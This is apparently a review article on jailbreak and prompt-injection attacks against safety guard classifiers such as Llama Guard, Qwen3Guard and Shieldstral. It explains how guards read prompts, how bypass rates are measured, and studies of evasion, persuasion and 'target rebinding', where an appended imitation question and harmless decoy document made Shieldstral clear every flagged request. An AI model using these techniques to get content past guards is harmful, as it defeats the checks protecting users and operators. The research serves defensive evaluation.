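# Jailbreak and prompt-injection attacks on safety classifiers built from instruction-tuned language models

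## How a chat model is turned into a safety classifier

A guard model, or guard, checks whether a text breaks a safety policy and blocks it if it does. Developers use guards to screen both the messages users send to chat assistants and the assistants' replies. In agents, where a language model calls software tools on a user's behalf, guards also screen the proposed actions and the documents the tools return.

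The first developers who wanted guardrails for chat assistants could borrow existing classifiers made for moderating online comments. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) found in *Llama Guard* that these were a poor fit. Each existing service enforced one fixed policy, did not distinguish a user's request from an assistant's reply, and ran on a small model that customers could reach only through an interface and could not retrain. Meta built Llama Guard by training a general language model to answer "safe" or "unsafe" when given a conversation. Many guards now work this way. They gain the breadth of a language model, but they also receive the policy, the instructions and the text being judged as one stream of tokens, and the person the guard is meant to check has written part of it.

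### From predicting text to giving verdicts

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights on a very large body of text until those predictions are good. The weights saved at the end of pretraining are called a base checkpoint. A base checkpoint only continues text, so when given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since lists of questions also occur in its training data.

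Instruction tuning keeps the pretraining objective but trains the model on sequences in which a user's instruction is followed by a suitable response. The resulting instruction-tuned checkpoint tends to carry out a request, whereas a base checkpoint would merely continue its text. Chat models also learn a template at this stage, with markers that separate the developer's system message, the user's turn and the assistant's turn.

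Turning a chat model into a guard takes one more round of fine-tuning. Inan and colleagues trained their model on instructions to classify a piece of content, with the correct label as the target response, and left the architecture unchanged. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the Qwen team at Alibaba, describes its generative guard in the same terms and explicitly treats moderation as an instruction-following task. The model receives written moderation instructions together with the content and generates an answer in a prescribed format, much as a chat model would if a user asked it to sort reviews into good and bad. There is no dedicated output for the verdict and no separate input for the policy. The model can therefore distinguish its instructions from the content only by wording, position and markers, and it must have learned what those cues mean.

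Several of these guards were built from pretrained models rather than chat models. According to Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* and *Llama-Guard-3-1B* model cards, the 8B and 1B versions of Llama Guard 3 start from the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B, respectively (8B stands for eight billion parameters). A weakness in Llama Guard 3 therefore can't simply be attributed to inherited chat training. NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025), by contrast, starts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. Generative Qwen3Guard also starts from instruction-tuned checkpoints.

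Guard training itself teaches a model to let text in its prompt decide the answer. Inan and colleagues wanted Llama Guard to consider only the categories listed in its prompt, so for some training examples they deleted every category that the content violated and changed the label to "safe". The label changed because the instructions did, while the content stayed the same. *Shieldstral* (2026), which introduces a guard with three billion parameters, uses the same idea far more heavily. Its training data pairs one harmful text with a question about a harm it contains, labelled "yes", and with a question about a related harm it doesn't contain, labelled "no". A guard trained this way is therefore likely to be sensitive to anything that looks like a question or a category list, whatever checkpoint it started from.

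The amount of training varies widely. Llama Guard was fine-tuned for 500 steps on three quarters of an annotated set of 13,997 prompts and responses. Generative Qwen3Guard used over 1.19 million samples, and Shieldstral used about 54.1 million. Fine-tuning clearly mattered for Shieldstral, whose base model never predicted a violation on the validation set for new policies before safety training.

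### One request through Llama Guard

Ollama is a program for running models on one's own computer. In an example on its *llama-guard3* page, a user asks how to go to the zoo and steal a llama. Before Llama Guard 3 processes this question, the surrounding software inserts it into a longer prompt. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes the layout of that prompt.

The prompt opens with the task, which is to check whether the user's messages contain unsafe content under the policy that follows. The policy is a numbered list of hazard categories, including violent crimes (S1), non-violent crimes (S2), indiscriminate weapons (S9) and self-harm (S11). The list runs to S13, and the 8B version adds S14 for abuse of code interpreters. Each category can appear as a bare name or with a description of what it covers. The conversation follows the list and contains the content slot, which holds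 the untrusted text, in this case the request about the llama. The prompt ends with an instruction to assess only the last user message, write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line, and list any violated categories on the second.

The model takes all of this as input and predicts the next token. For the llama request, it outputs "unsafe", then S2 on the next line, since stealing an animal is a non-violent crime. To screen an assistant's reply, the developer uses almost the same prompt, but puts both the request and the reply into the conversation and changes the word that specifies whose message to assess.

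Meta notes that the tags around the categories and the conversation are ordinary text, not special tokens reserved by the chat template. A user can therefore type them. The content slot also sits in the middle of the guard's instructions, separated from them only by those tags and whatever the model has learned about them.

The first generated word also carries more information than it shows. Inan and colleagues chose an output format in which "safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token, so that a developer can read a score from the probability of the first token and need not settle for the bare word. With two possible answers the arithmetic is short. Shieldstral, which answers "yes" or "no" to a safety question, keeps only the logits of those two tokens and computes

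s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)),

where z_yes and z_no are the two logits and s is the score. Dividing through by exp(z_yes) shows that s depends only on the difference z_yes − z_no, the logit gap. A gap of 3 gives a score of about 0.95, a gap of 0 gives exactly 0.5, and a negative gap gives less than 0.5. At the usual cut-off of 0.5 the verdict is therefore the sign of one number.

### Taxonomies, written policies, heads and typed answers

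Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard all come with a standard list of harms supplied by their developers, though the boundary of this group is loose. Meta lets customers replace Llama Guard's categories. *Shieldstral* counts ShieldGemma among the guards whose policy users may modify, while Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, tests ShieldGemma as a guard with a fixed taxonomy.

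Qwen3Guard adds a third label, "controversial", to the usual "safe" and "unsafe". The label covers content on which reasonable policies differ, and the application decides whether to treat it as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The Qwen team found controversial cases by training pairs of models on differently weighted data and selecting the items on which the models disagreed. Qwen3Guard's taxonomy also has a category for jailbreaks, defined as content that explicitly tries to override a model's system prompt, so the generative guard's policy covers at least some attacks. A second variant, Stream Qwen3Guard, replaces the written verdict with a small classification layer that scores a reply token by token as the assistant produces it.

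In another family of classifiers, the developer writes the policy from scratch. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, with 20 billion parameters, reads the policy from the system message and reasons at length before giving a label. Kanwat notes that OpenAI post-trained the model to respect an instruction hierarchy, in which system messages outrank user messages, and that the content cannot cross the role boundary separating it from the policy. In principle, this is a stronger arrangement than Llama Guard's plain-text tags. Shieldstral has no such boundary. Its user message contains labelled fields for an instruction on how strict to be, the safety question and the document, which holds the content to be classified.

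Shieldstral also draws on both a base model and an instruction-tuned one. Its developers at Mistral AI fine-tuned the base checkpoint Ministral-3B-Base-2512, then blended the resulting weights with those of the instruction-tuned Ministral, which received a weight of 0.1. They report that blending generally improved the results. On their validation set for unfamiliar policies, it raised the F1 score (defined below) of one fine-tuned version from 61.1% to 65.3%, but that of another by only 0.2 points.

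Prompt Guard 2 is a head-based classifier, meaning that a small output layer on top of the model gives one score per label. The underlying model is an encoder, which turns a whole text into internal representations and generates no text. Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M* card lists two sizes, built from Microsoft's mDeBERTa-base and DeBERTa-xsmall, neither of which is a chat model. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documentation adds that the model needs no particular prompt structure. The input is just the string to classify, so there are no written instructions next to the content for an attacker to imitate.

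Prompt Guard 2 also differs from Llama Guard in its task. It labels a text "malicious" if the text contains an explicit attempt to override a model's earlier instructions, whether or not it asks for anything harmful. A blunt request for help with a crime can therefore be "benign". This means a difference between the two models' results may come entirely from the task rather than the output layer.

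Typed decision models are the newest design. Such a model takes a text and a question with a set of options, each with a short name and a written definition, and returns a probability for every option (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, *One Word Opens the Gate*, 2026). It generates no text. The commercial model Jev introduced the interface and is available only through an API (*Confidence Is Not a Promise*, 2026). Open-weight versions run on encoders. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) uses one called Laya, which is built on ModernBERT-large. The answers are limited to the given options, but the model still reads the question and the definitions as text, and in some implementations it reads the option names too.

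| Guard | Starting checkpoint | Where the policy comes from | How the verdict is read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Pretrained Llama 3.1 8B or Llama 3.2 1B | Standard categories in the prompt | Generated "safe" or "unsafe", or the probability of that first token |
| ShieldGemma | A Gemma model | Standard harm definitions | Score from the probabilities of its label tokens |
| Qwen3Guard (generative) | Instruction-tuned Qwen3 | Standard categories in the prompt | One of three generated labels, or their probabilities |
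| gpt-oss-safeguard | A reasoning model trained on an instruction hierarchy | Developer's text in the system message | Generated label after reasoning |
| Shieldstral | Ministral 3B base, with some instruct weights blended in | Developer's instruction and question in the user message | Score from the logits of "yes" and "no" |
| Prompt Guard 2 | mDeBERTa or DeBERTa encoder | Learned in training, no written policy | Score from a classification head |
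| Laya (typed decision model) | ModernBERT-large encoder | Developer's question and option definitions | One probability per option |

### What the attacker controls

Attackers in this literature have limited access. Kanwat assumes an attacker who controls only the content being classified and cannot change the weights, the policy, the system prompt, the way the guard generates its answer, or the cut-off that turns a score into a verdict. The content may be the user's own message, a web page retrieved by an agent, the output of a tool, or an earlier turn of the conversation. In the last three cases, the attacker may be someone other than the user.

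Attackers differ in what they know about a judge as well as in what they control. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses three levels of knowledge in its study of safety judges. At the lowest, the attacker sees only whether a message got through. At the middle level, which the paper treats as the realistic default, the attacker also knows the questions the judge answers, because vendors publish recommended ones. At the highest, the attacker buys access to the same judge and optimises against it offline. If the guard is open-weight, the attacker can also study its weights directly. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence, usually with access to its scores. Testing a defence only against fixed attacks is not a hard test.

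Kanwat requires the harmful request to remain present and readable in any text the guard clears, because a request mangled beyond recognition would be useless to the attacker. He does not study attacks that reword or disguise the request. He measures success at the guard, so an assistant behind it might still refuse a request that the guard cleared.

Azizi and colleagues make similar assumptions for agents. They trust the policy, the definitions of the options and the code around the guard, and let the attacker control one span of the text. They also consider a second attacker, who can influence the names of the options when an application loads them from an outside file. This can happen in some deployments, but it is a different kind of access, so its results should not be mixed with the others.

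### How the measurements work

Suppose that a guard screens 500 messages, 100 of them harmful and 400 benign. The numbers are invented.

| | Guard flags | Guard clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign | 40 | 360 | 400 |

The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful messages that the guard clears, here 20 of 100, or 20%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign messages that it flags, here 40 of 400, or 10%. Azizi and colleagues call false negatives fail-open errors and false positives fail-closed errors. Recall is the share of harmful messages that the guard flags (80%), and precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful (80 of 120, or 67%). The F1 score, common in guard reports, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, about 73% in this example.

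All these figures depend on the threshold, the score at which the guard starts to flag messages. Lowering it catches more harmful messages but also flags more benign ones. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to detect prompt injections and looked for a threshold that would minimise misses. At 0.0527 the model missed nothing on the calibration data but flagged 98.6% of the benign texts. Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes show a milder version of the same trade-off. On English prompts, the 8B model's F1 on the ToxicChat benchmark is 68.9% in strict mode and 82.8% in loose mode, while on the Aegis benchmark it is 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode.

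AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, counting ties as half. If three harmful texts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and two benign texts score 0.4 and 0.1, the harmful text scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them without changing their order leaves it unchanged, as *From Detection to Decision* points out for the usual recalibration methods.

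A classifier with a high AUROC can still miss most attacks at the low false-positive rates that an application handling millions of ordinary messages needs. On Meta's private benchmark of English jailbreaks, the first Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.987 but caught only 21.2% of attacks at a threshold that flagged 1% of benign texts. The 86M version of Prompt Guard 2 had an AUROC of 0.998 and caught 97.5% of attacks at the same false-positive rate.

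These metrics are all measured without an attack. The bypass rate measures how often an attack succeeds. It counts only the harmful items that the guard flags without the attack, and is the share of them that the guard clears with the attack. In the invented example, the 20 harmful messages that already passed are therefore excluded. If the attack gets 60 of the other 80 through, the bypass rate is 75%, and 80 of the 100 harmful messages now reach the assistant.

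Guards differ widely in how many harmful items they catch before any attack, which affects how to interpret a bypass rate. On Kanwat's sample from public benchmarks, at a threshold of 0.5 for the guards that return scores, the 0.6B Qwen3Guard missed 10.7% of harmful items and flagged 27.8% of benign ones, while the 2B ShieldGemma missed 72.0% and flagged 2.8%. Llama Guard 3 1B (37.7% missed, 15.8% falsely flagged), gpt-oss-safeguard (43.5% and 12.0%) and Shieldstral (50.0% and 6.7%) came in between. Some of the benign items were chosen because guards tend to flag them by mistake, so ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer false alarms. A bypass rate covers only the harmful items a guard caught before the attack, which were 168 of 600 for ShieldGemma and 536 of 600 for Qwen3Guard, so the same rate could mean quite different things for the person running the system.

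Studies also differ in what they count as a flagged request and as a successful attack. Kanwat's main experiment on Shieldstral includes only requests that score above 0.9 without an attack, while his benchmark of five guards includes those that score 0.5 or higher. Li and colleagues route each message to one of several outcomes, including human review, and don't count an attack as successful if it only moves a message from blocked to review. Kanwat's main experiment has 75 requests, so even if an attack never succeeds, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate reaches up to 5%.

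## What jailbreak, prompt injection and evasion mean when the target is a classifier

A bypass rate measures how often an attack gets harmful texts past a guard, but not how the attack works. The usual names for attacks come mostly from work on chat assistants and don't quite fit a model that only labels text.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chat model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard defines it in much the same way. A guard labels text instead of answering it, so it has no refusals to get around. It succeeds if it labels the jailbreak unsafe, whether or not the jailbreak would have worked on the assistant behind it. The attacker therefore needs a text that the guard labels safe and that still works on the assistant. These aims can conflict, because a long role-play that gets past the assistant's refusals may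 be what leads the guard to label the text unsafe.

In prompt injection, text from an untrusted source contains instructions that a model follows in place of its developer's. People also use the term loosely for any inserted text that changes a classifier's verdict, even if it contains no instruction. Evasion is an older term from research on spam and malware filters, where an attacker disguises a bad item so the filter no longer recognises it.

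A guard reported to have "fallen to prompt injection" could have failed in several quite different ways, so it is more useful to classify failures by what the guard did with the text.

### Four ways for a spam filter to fail

Suppose a company builds a spam filter from a chat model and instructs it to label each incoming email "spam" or "fine". A man selling counterfeit watches wants his advert delivered.

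He could rewrite the advert as a chatty letter from a fellow collector who happens to mention a good shop. If the filter labels the letter "fine", this is evasion. The filter did its usual task on the right email but got the answer wrong, and nothing in the email was addressed to the filter. Misspellings, padding and meaningless strings found by automated search are also forms of evasion. In 2024, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues showed in *PRP* that guard models are vulnerable to universal perturbations, meaning added text that works on many different harmful items.

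He could instead leave the advert unchanged and add a request for the filter to call it "fine", or a claim that the IT department has already approved it. If the filter's verdict depends on that addition, the attack is persuasion.

In target rebinding, the attacker follows the advert with text that looks like the next email in the queue, such as an invitation to an office lunch. The filter labels the invitation "fine". The surrounding software applies that label to the whole message and delivers the advert.

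In the fourth failure, the filter produces no verdict. For example, an email asks which strap would suit a steel watch, and the filter recommends brown leather instead of classifying the email. The email then gets through only if the software delivers unlabeled messages rather than holding them.

These failures need different fixes. More examples of disguised adverts would help against evasion, and training the filter to disregard instructions inside emails would help against persuasion. As Kanwat points out, telling a guard to ignore such instructions doesn't prevent rebinding, because that attack doesn't need any instructions. The lunch invitation, for example, contains no instructions about how to label anything.

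### Controls that tell them apart

The filter returns the same word in the first three cases, so its output alone can't show which failure occurred. Researchers find out by varying the added text and checking whether the verdict changes.

One control is neutral filler, harmless text about as long as the attack, such as a weather report pasted below the advert. If the filter then delivers the advert, extra text was enough, and there is no reason to suppose that the filter followed an instruction. A second control is the instruction without the imitation email around it. The third keeps both the instruction and the imitation email but makes that email harmful too, replacing the lunch invitation with an advert for miracle diet pills. A filter that is classifying the imitation email instead of the original will now output "spam", while one that is following the instruction to answer "fine" should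 still output "fine".

The table gives the result that each explanation predicts.

| How the attack works | Neutral filler | Instruction alone | Second email is also spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion: harmless padding dilutes the advert | Delivered | Blocked | Blocked |
| Evasion: unusual formatting upsets the filter | Blocked | Blocked | Delivered |
| Persuasion | Blocked | Delivered | Delivered |
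| Target rebinding | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Only the filler control distinguishes rebinding from mere sensitivity to padding. The last column can't do this by itself, because a filter that is only sensitive to padding would also block the combined message, since adding diet pills to an advert for watches doesn't dilute it. Results from real guards are percentages, and the same attack may work for different reasons on different guards, but the pattern can still be clear. When Kanwat ran all three controls on Shieldstral, the results matched the bottom row.

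Evasion by rewording needs a different control, because the attacker has added no text that the tester could swap out. The tester has to show that the guard flags the original wording and that the new wording still asks for the same harmful thing. The second condition can be hard to show. For example, Li and colleagues added a sentence that narrows a harmful request to the question of why anyone would make it, and they acknowledge that a judge that lets the new message through isn't necessarily wrong.

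Persuasion includes both commands and claims, which the instruction-alone control can't separate unless the tester uses several wordings. A command ("label this fine") works only if the filter acts on commands. A claim ("IT has approved this") could work on a filter that has never followed an instruction, if approved emails in its training data were usually harmless. A successful false claim is therefore weaker evidence of instruction-following than a successful command.

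To detect the fourth failure, the tester has to read the guard's whole reply. The tester should also run ordinary harmless texts through the same prompt. If the guard responds conversationally to those too, the attack may not have caused the failure.

### The standard argument, premise by premise

There is a common explanation of why guards built from language models should be easy to attack. Fortune (2025), reporting on the release of gpt-oss-safeguard, described prompt injections as prompts that "trick the classifier into disregarding the policy it is supposed to be enforcing". Written out, the reasoning is:

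1. Guards are chat models with some extra training, so they inherit the habit of following instructions.
2. The text that a guard judges can contain instructions.
3. Therefore the text can command the guard.

The first premise is doubtful for some guards. Inan and colleagues built the original Llama Guard on Llama 2 7B, which they describe as a pretrained model. When they asked Llama 2 7B to classify messages from the ToxicChat benchmark, it produced only malformed output instead of a usable "safe" or "unsafe". Llama Guard's ability to follow classification instructions must therefore have come largely from its guard training. The word "inherit" is wrong in this case, although Llama Guard could still be vulnerable to commands. The cleanest test of the premise would be to give a base checkpoint and its instruction-tuned version the same guard training, then attack both. Comparing a guard with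 the chat model it came from is a weaker test because it shows only how the behaviour changed.

The second premise is true of any text box, but it matters only if instructions typed into the content slot reach the guard in a form that it could treat as the developer's. Experiments with role boundaries and reserved markers around the content are relevant to this premise. So are rebinding attacks, which exploit the shared stream of tokens and would work even if the first premise were false.

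Even if both premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a guard might follow its developer's instructions and treat those in the content slot as material to be judged. Ordinary guard training encourages this. The prompts in Llama Guard's training set were the opening messages of conversations from Anthropic's harmlessness data, and the correct output was a label, whatever the message asked for. Each of these examples trains the model to classify a request instead of fulfilling it. It is less obvious that this would carry over to an instruction about the verdict itself, since a command to answer "safe" resembles the guard's own instructions much more than a request for a recipe does.

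Adding only an instruction or a justification to the judged text has so far rarely changed a classifier's verdict. Li and colleagues tried direct injections and self-justifying statements on harmful requests that each of their systems had blocked. These got at most 6% of the blocked requests past any system, and telling the judge to ignore its question never worked. The systems included general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra, prompted to act as judges. Such models follow instructions very well, so being good at following instructions clearly doesn't mean a judge will obey the text it is judging. Kanwat found much the same for dedicated guards, where attacks made only of instructions got at most 7.0% of flagged items past each of four guards and 20.2% past ShieldGemma.

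Both studies tested only a handful of fixed wordings for these attacks, and an attacker who could search for better ones would probably succeed more often. The results also depend on the task. When Li and colleagues switched from harmful requests to phishing emails, simply stating that the email was a training example got more than half of the flagged emails past Llama Guard 3. The statement was a claim rather than a command, so the attack counts as persuasion and doesn't show that the guard was following instructions.

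### What the developers warned about

The developers of two of these guards published their own warnings. In their limitations section, Inan and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might use prompt injection to change how Llama Guard behaves or to bypass it. The only reason they give is that the guard is a large language model. They don't mention its starting checkpoint or its training on instructions, and they report no test of such an attack.

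The Llama Guard paper also warns about something close to the fourth failure. Llama Guard can continue any text, and if someone prompts it as a chat model, it may produce unethical or unsafe language, mainly because it never had safety training for chat. Outside contractors probed the model and found no risks beyond those of Llama 2 7B. The warning concerns people who deliberately misuse the downloaded weights. The paper doesn't discuss a guard that starts chatting when it should be screening messages.

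OpenAI ran tests on gpt-oss-safeguard, which it built from its general-purpose gpt-oss models in sizes of 20 and 120 billion parameters. In the hijacking test, the system message forbids the model to say "access granted" unless a secret condition is met, and the user tries to make the model say it anyway. The model passes if it follows the system message. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The 20-billion-parameter model scored 0.512. If that is a pass rate, the user got the forbidden phrase nearly half the time.

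The same part of the report has several related tests. In phrase protection, the model must never output a certain phrase, whatever the user tries. In password protection, it must keep a password secret.

| Test (higher is better) | gpt-oss-120b | Guard, 120B | gpt-oss-20b | Guard, 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | 0.780 | 0.728 | 0.639 | 0.512 |
| Phrase protection, rule in system message | 0.912 | 0.807 | 0.793 | 0.642 |
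| Phrase protection, rule in developer message | 0.909 | 0.789 | 0.661 | 0.439 |
| Password protection, rule in system message | 0.965 | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.930 |
| System prompt extraction | 0.832 | 0.993 | 0.881 | 0.867 |

(For the phrase and password tests, OpenAI's own table labels the last column "120b" a second time, evidently by mistake.)

All these tests used the guard as a chat assistant, not as a classifier, so a score of 0.512 does not imply a bypass rate of 49%. A model that outputs a forbidden phrase in conversation might still label a bomb recipe correctly. OpenAI advises against using these models as chat assistants, and therefore regards resistance to user instructions as less important in them than in its assistants.

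The comparison with the parent models bears on the first premise. Both guards did worse than their parents on hijacking and phrase protection, even though OpenAI trained them on the instruction hierarchy. The larger guard did improve markedly at keeping its system prompt secret. If the weakness were merely left over from chat training, we would expect guard training to reduce it or leave it unchanged, but some of it seems to have arisen during the conversion into a guard. OpenAI says more research is needed to explain the drop.

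### Ten guards on old and new prompts

Young (2025) ran a much broader test in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, using ten downloadable guards and 1,445 English prompts in 21 categories. Most of the prompts came from public collections, including JailbreakBench, two sets of known jailbreaks and ordinary questions from OpenAssistant. Young added 145 new prompts, many of which present a request as part of professional work, such as a security audit or academic research. Each guard ran once on each prompt, and parsing rules converted its reply to "refuse" or "allow".

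| Guard | Harmful refused | Harmless allowed | Overall accuracy | Public prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.0% | 91.2% | 85.3% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.0% | 91.8% | 82.8% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 77.1% | 88.0% | 81.0% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 44.9% | 94.3% | 62.4% | 66.2% | 27.6% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 44.8% | 89.8% | 60.7% | 64.8% | 24.1% |
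| Llama Guard 3 1B | 57.6% | 64.1% | 59.9% | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 49.9% | 65.7% | 55.5% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 32.2% | 95.9% | 54.7% | 57.5% | 29.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 21.8% | 97.3% | 48.4% | 51.1% | 24.8% |
| LlamaGuard 7B (community version) | 4.5% | 99.4% | 38.0% | not given | not given |

Young concludes that every guard gets substantially worse on unfamiliar attacks, and suggests that some developers may have trained on the public benchmarks. Qwen3Guard's score falls by 57 points. However, overall accuracy is a poor measure here because it depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. The listed sizes of the sources add up to 1,545 prompts, but the stated totals and the error analysis are consistent with 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts, or 1,445 in all. With that mix, a guard that refused every prompt would score 64.7%, higher than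 seven of the ten guards tested.

The share of harmful prompts also differs between the two sets, at about 62% of the public prompts (800 of 1,300) and 93% of the new ones (135 of 145). A guard that allows nearly everything will therefore score lower on the new set even if it spots harm equally well in both. This explains nearly all of Llama Guard 3 8B's fall from 51.1% to 24.8%. Calculated from the published percentages, its refusal rate for harmful prompts was 21–22% on the public set and between 19% and 27% on the new one. Qwen3Guard's rate, calculated the same way, fell from 90–91% to 29–36%, so it was worse at spotting harm in the new set.

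The cause of the gap is less certain. Some of the prompts that Young counts as harmful would not seem harmful to everyone, such as one that asks which household chemicals should never be mixed and another that pleads for a refund after the deadline because of a death in the family. The annotators agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.89), but the guards apply their own developers' policies, and Llama Guard 3 has no category for late refund requests. A guard that allows such a prompt may be applying its policy correctly. Young acknowledges that contamination is unproven and that the gap could also come from a change of style or from real differences in ability.

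The study also provides little evidence about how the attacks work. The new prompts aren't paired with plainly worded versions that the guards had already caught, so the data can't be used to compute a bypass rate or separate evasion from persuasion. The error rates by category do give a hint. They were 96.8% for prompts framed as corporate business, 56.9% for jailbreaks collected in the wild, which were written to command a chat model, and between 8.9% and 27.8% for the harmful JailbreakBench categories. The printed examples of business framing contain no instructions to the guard, so they are cases of evasion or of disagreement over what counts as harmful.

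### Guards that answer the request

Young found that two guards sometimes replied to the prompt like an assistant instead of classifying it. Young calls this "helpful mode" and reports it in 13.6% of responses from NVIDIA's Nemotron guard and 11.1% from IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B. If these percentages are of all 1,445 prompts, that would be about 197 and 160 replies.

These counts come from an automated search for long, conversational replies. Young checked a sample by hand and found that it fitted the pattern, but gives neither the size of the sample nor its error rate. The counts are best taken as rough estimates of how often the two guards gave conversational replies, not how often they produced something harmful. Young describes social-engineering scripts, disinformation articles and step-by-step instructions among the outputs, but the run capped every reply at 128 tokens, or roughly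 a hundred English words, which leaves little room for a complete article or a detailed guide.

The four printed examples are milder than that description. In one, the Nemotron guard plays a customer-service agent and asks for an order number. In another, Granite Guardian begins a mock news story about coffee making people immortal. In a third, Granite Guardian answers an ordinary question about how a company might verify financial transactions. Only the fourth prompt contains a command to ignore earlier instructions, and the Nemotron guard responds as an unrestricted persona that says it will break the rules. An ordinary request could therefore be enough to make a guard abandon its task, without a command to do so.

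Replies without a usable verdict may have been more common than helpful mode. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B correctly refused 49.9% of the harmful prompts, and Young reports elsewhere that it allowed 12.5%. The remaining 37.6% presumably had no verdict that the parsing rules could read. The same calculation for harmless prompts gives 8.6%. Unreadable replies would explain much of the guard's low score, which is otherwise surprising because the same model was among the top three on GuardBench, a third-party comparison of guards, according to IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*.

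The difference between 37.6% and 8.6% could have arisen because harmful prompts made the guard stop classifying. It could also have come from the parser, which accepted certain keywords as signs of "allow" and so may have counted friendly answers to harmless questions as correct verdicts. The prompt format is another possible cause. When Young gave five of the guards each other's templates, between 13% and 21% of the Nemotron guard's outputs were unreadable, which Young attributes to trouble with unfamiliar formats. Counting chatty replies to harmless prompts, under the guard's own template, would have helped separate the effect of the attack from that of the set-up.

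Young suspects that the behaviour is left over from the models' earlier training as assistants. That is plausible for the Nemotron guard, which NVIDIA built from an instruction-tuned checkpoint. Its failure is the most direct sign in these tests that chat behaviour can survive guard training. However, Qwen3Guard also started from an instruction-tuned checkpoint, and Young reports no such replies from it. Inherited chat training is evidently not enough to cause the failure, and the amount or kind of guard training may matter more. Young also proposes that guards trained for classification from scratch would be less prone to it, but did not test any.

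In most applications, only the surrounding software reads the guard's output, so the user would see the fake news story only if the developer passed it on or displayed it in an error message. This limits the practical danger when, as Young argues, a guard in helpful mode becomes a source of harmful content itself. The greater risk is that the software lets a message through because the guard's reply doesn't contain "unsafe". Developers can prevent this by blocking any message for which the guard returns no valid label. A developer who reads only the probabilities of the label words would still get a score, and might never notice that the guard had been about to answer the question.

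## Whether guards obey the text or judge the wrong text

A developer reading a guard's output can easily see when it has answered a question instead of classifying it. Target rebinding is harder to notice because the guard returns an ordinary verdict about the wrong text. Kanwat, an independent researcher, designed his October 2026 experiments to distinguish rebinding from persuasion, first on Shieldstral and then on other guards. He is the only author, but he wrote down his predictions before the main runs, listed the ones that failed, and released his benchmark, code and result files.

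Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had already seen a version of this problem in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*. They got past all five existing classifiers they tested by having a chat model format its reply to steer the classifier towards judging the wrong text.

### The last complete task

Shieldstral suits this kind of test because its prompt has clearly separated parts. The layout on its model card, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, puts the document last, after the instruction and the safety question, so the attacker's text follows everything the developer wrote.

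An attacker can follow a harmful request with an imitation of the guard's own question and a second, harmless document, which Kanwat calls a decoy. The model then receives two pairs of question and document, and the labels don't show which pair came from the developer.

Kanwat hypothesizes that the guard grades the last complete task in its input. A task is complete when it has a text to grade and the fields the guard is supposed to apply to that text, such as a question or a policy. The required fields depend on the guard's prompt format.

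If he is right, imitations that lack a question or a document should mostly fail. Imitations with a harmful decoy should also fail, like the spam advert followed by a second spam email.

### Taking the imitation apart

Kanwat took 100 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and kept the 75 that Shieldstral scored above 0.9 without an attack. He added different parts of an imitation task after each request and counted how many requests then scored below 0.5.

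| Text added after the request | Requests cleared |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| Harmless filler of similar length | 0% |
| An instruction to disregard the text above | 0% |
| The same instruction, presented as a field of the guard's prompt | 0% |
| That field and an imitation question | 0% |
| An imitation document | 9% |
| An imitation question and document | 100% |
| An imitation instruction field, question and document | 92% |

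The imitation document had little effect without a question, but with both added, Shieldstral classified every request as safe. The median score fell from 0.986 to 0.016, or from about +4.3 to about −4.1 in logit gap. Shieldstral became about as confident that the text was safe as it had been that the request was harmful, whereas we would expect more scores near 0.5 if the added text had only made the guard less certain. Even a cut-off of 0.1 would have missed 84% of the requests.

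Filler had no effect in this experiment, and harmless text without labels cleared only 4.3% of flagged items in Kanwat's later benchmark. Dilution therefore explains little of Shieldstral's failure, at least when the attacker can't use the guard's score to choose the filler.

The imitation cleared only 15% of requests when Kanwat put the same question and document before the request. It needed labels, but their exact style did not matter. Each of seven styles cleared between 83% and 100% of requests, while the same words without labels cleared none. The attacker also did not need to know the developer's question, since paraphrases of it cleared up to 100% and a generic safety question cleared 89%.

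The wording of the developer's policy affected the results much less than Kanwat had expected. Across eight wordings, each with a matching imitation question, the median bypass rate was 99% and the lowest was 87%. A developer can't expect much protection from rephrasing the policy or keeping it secret.

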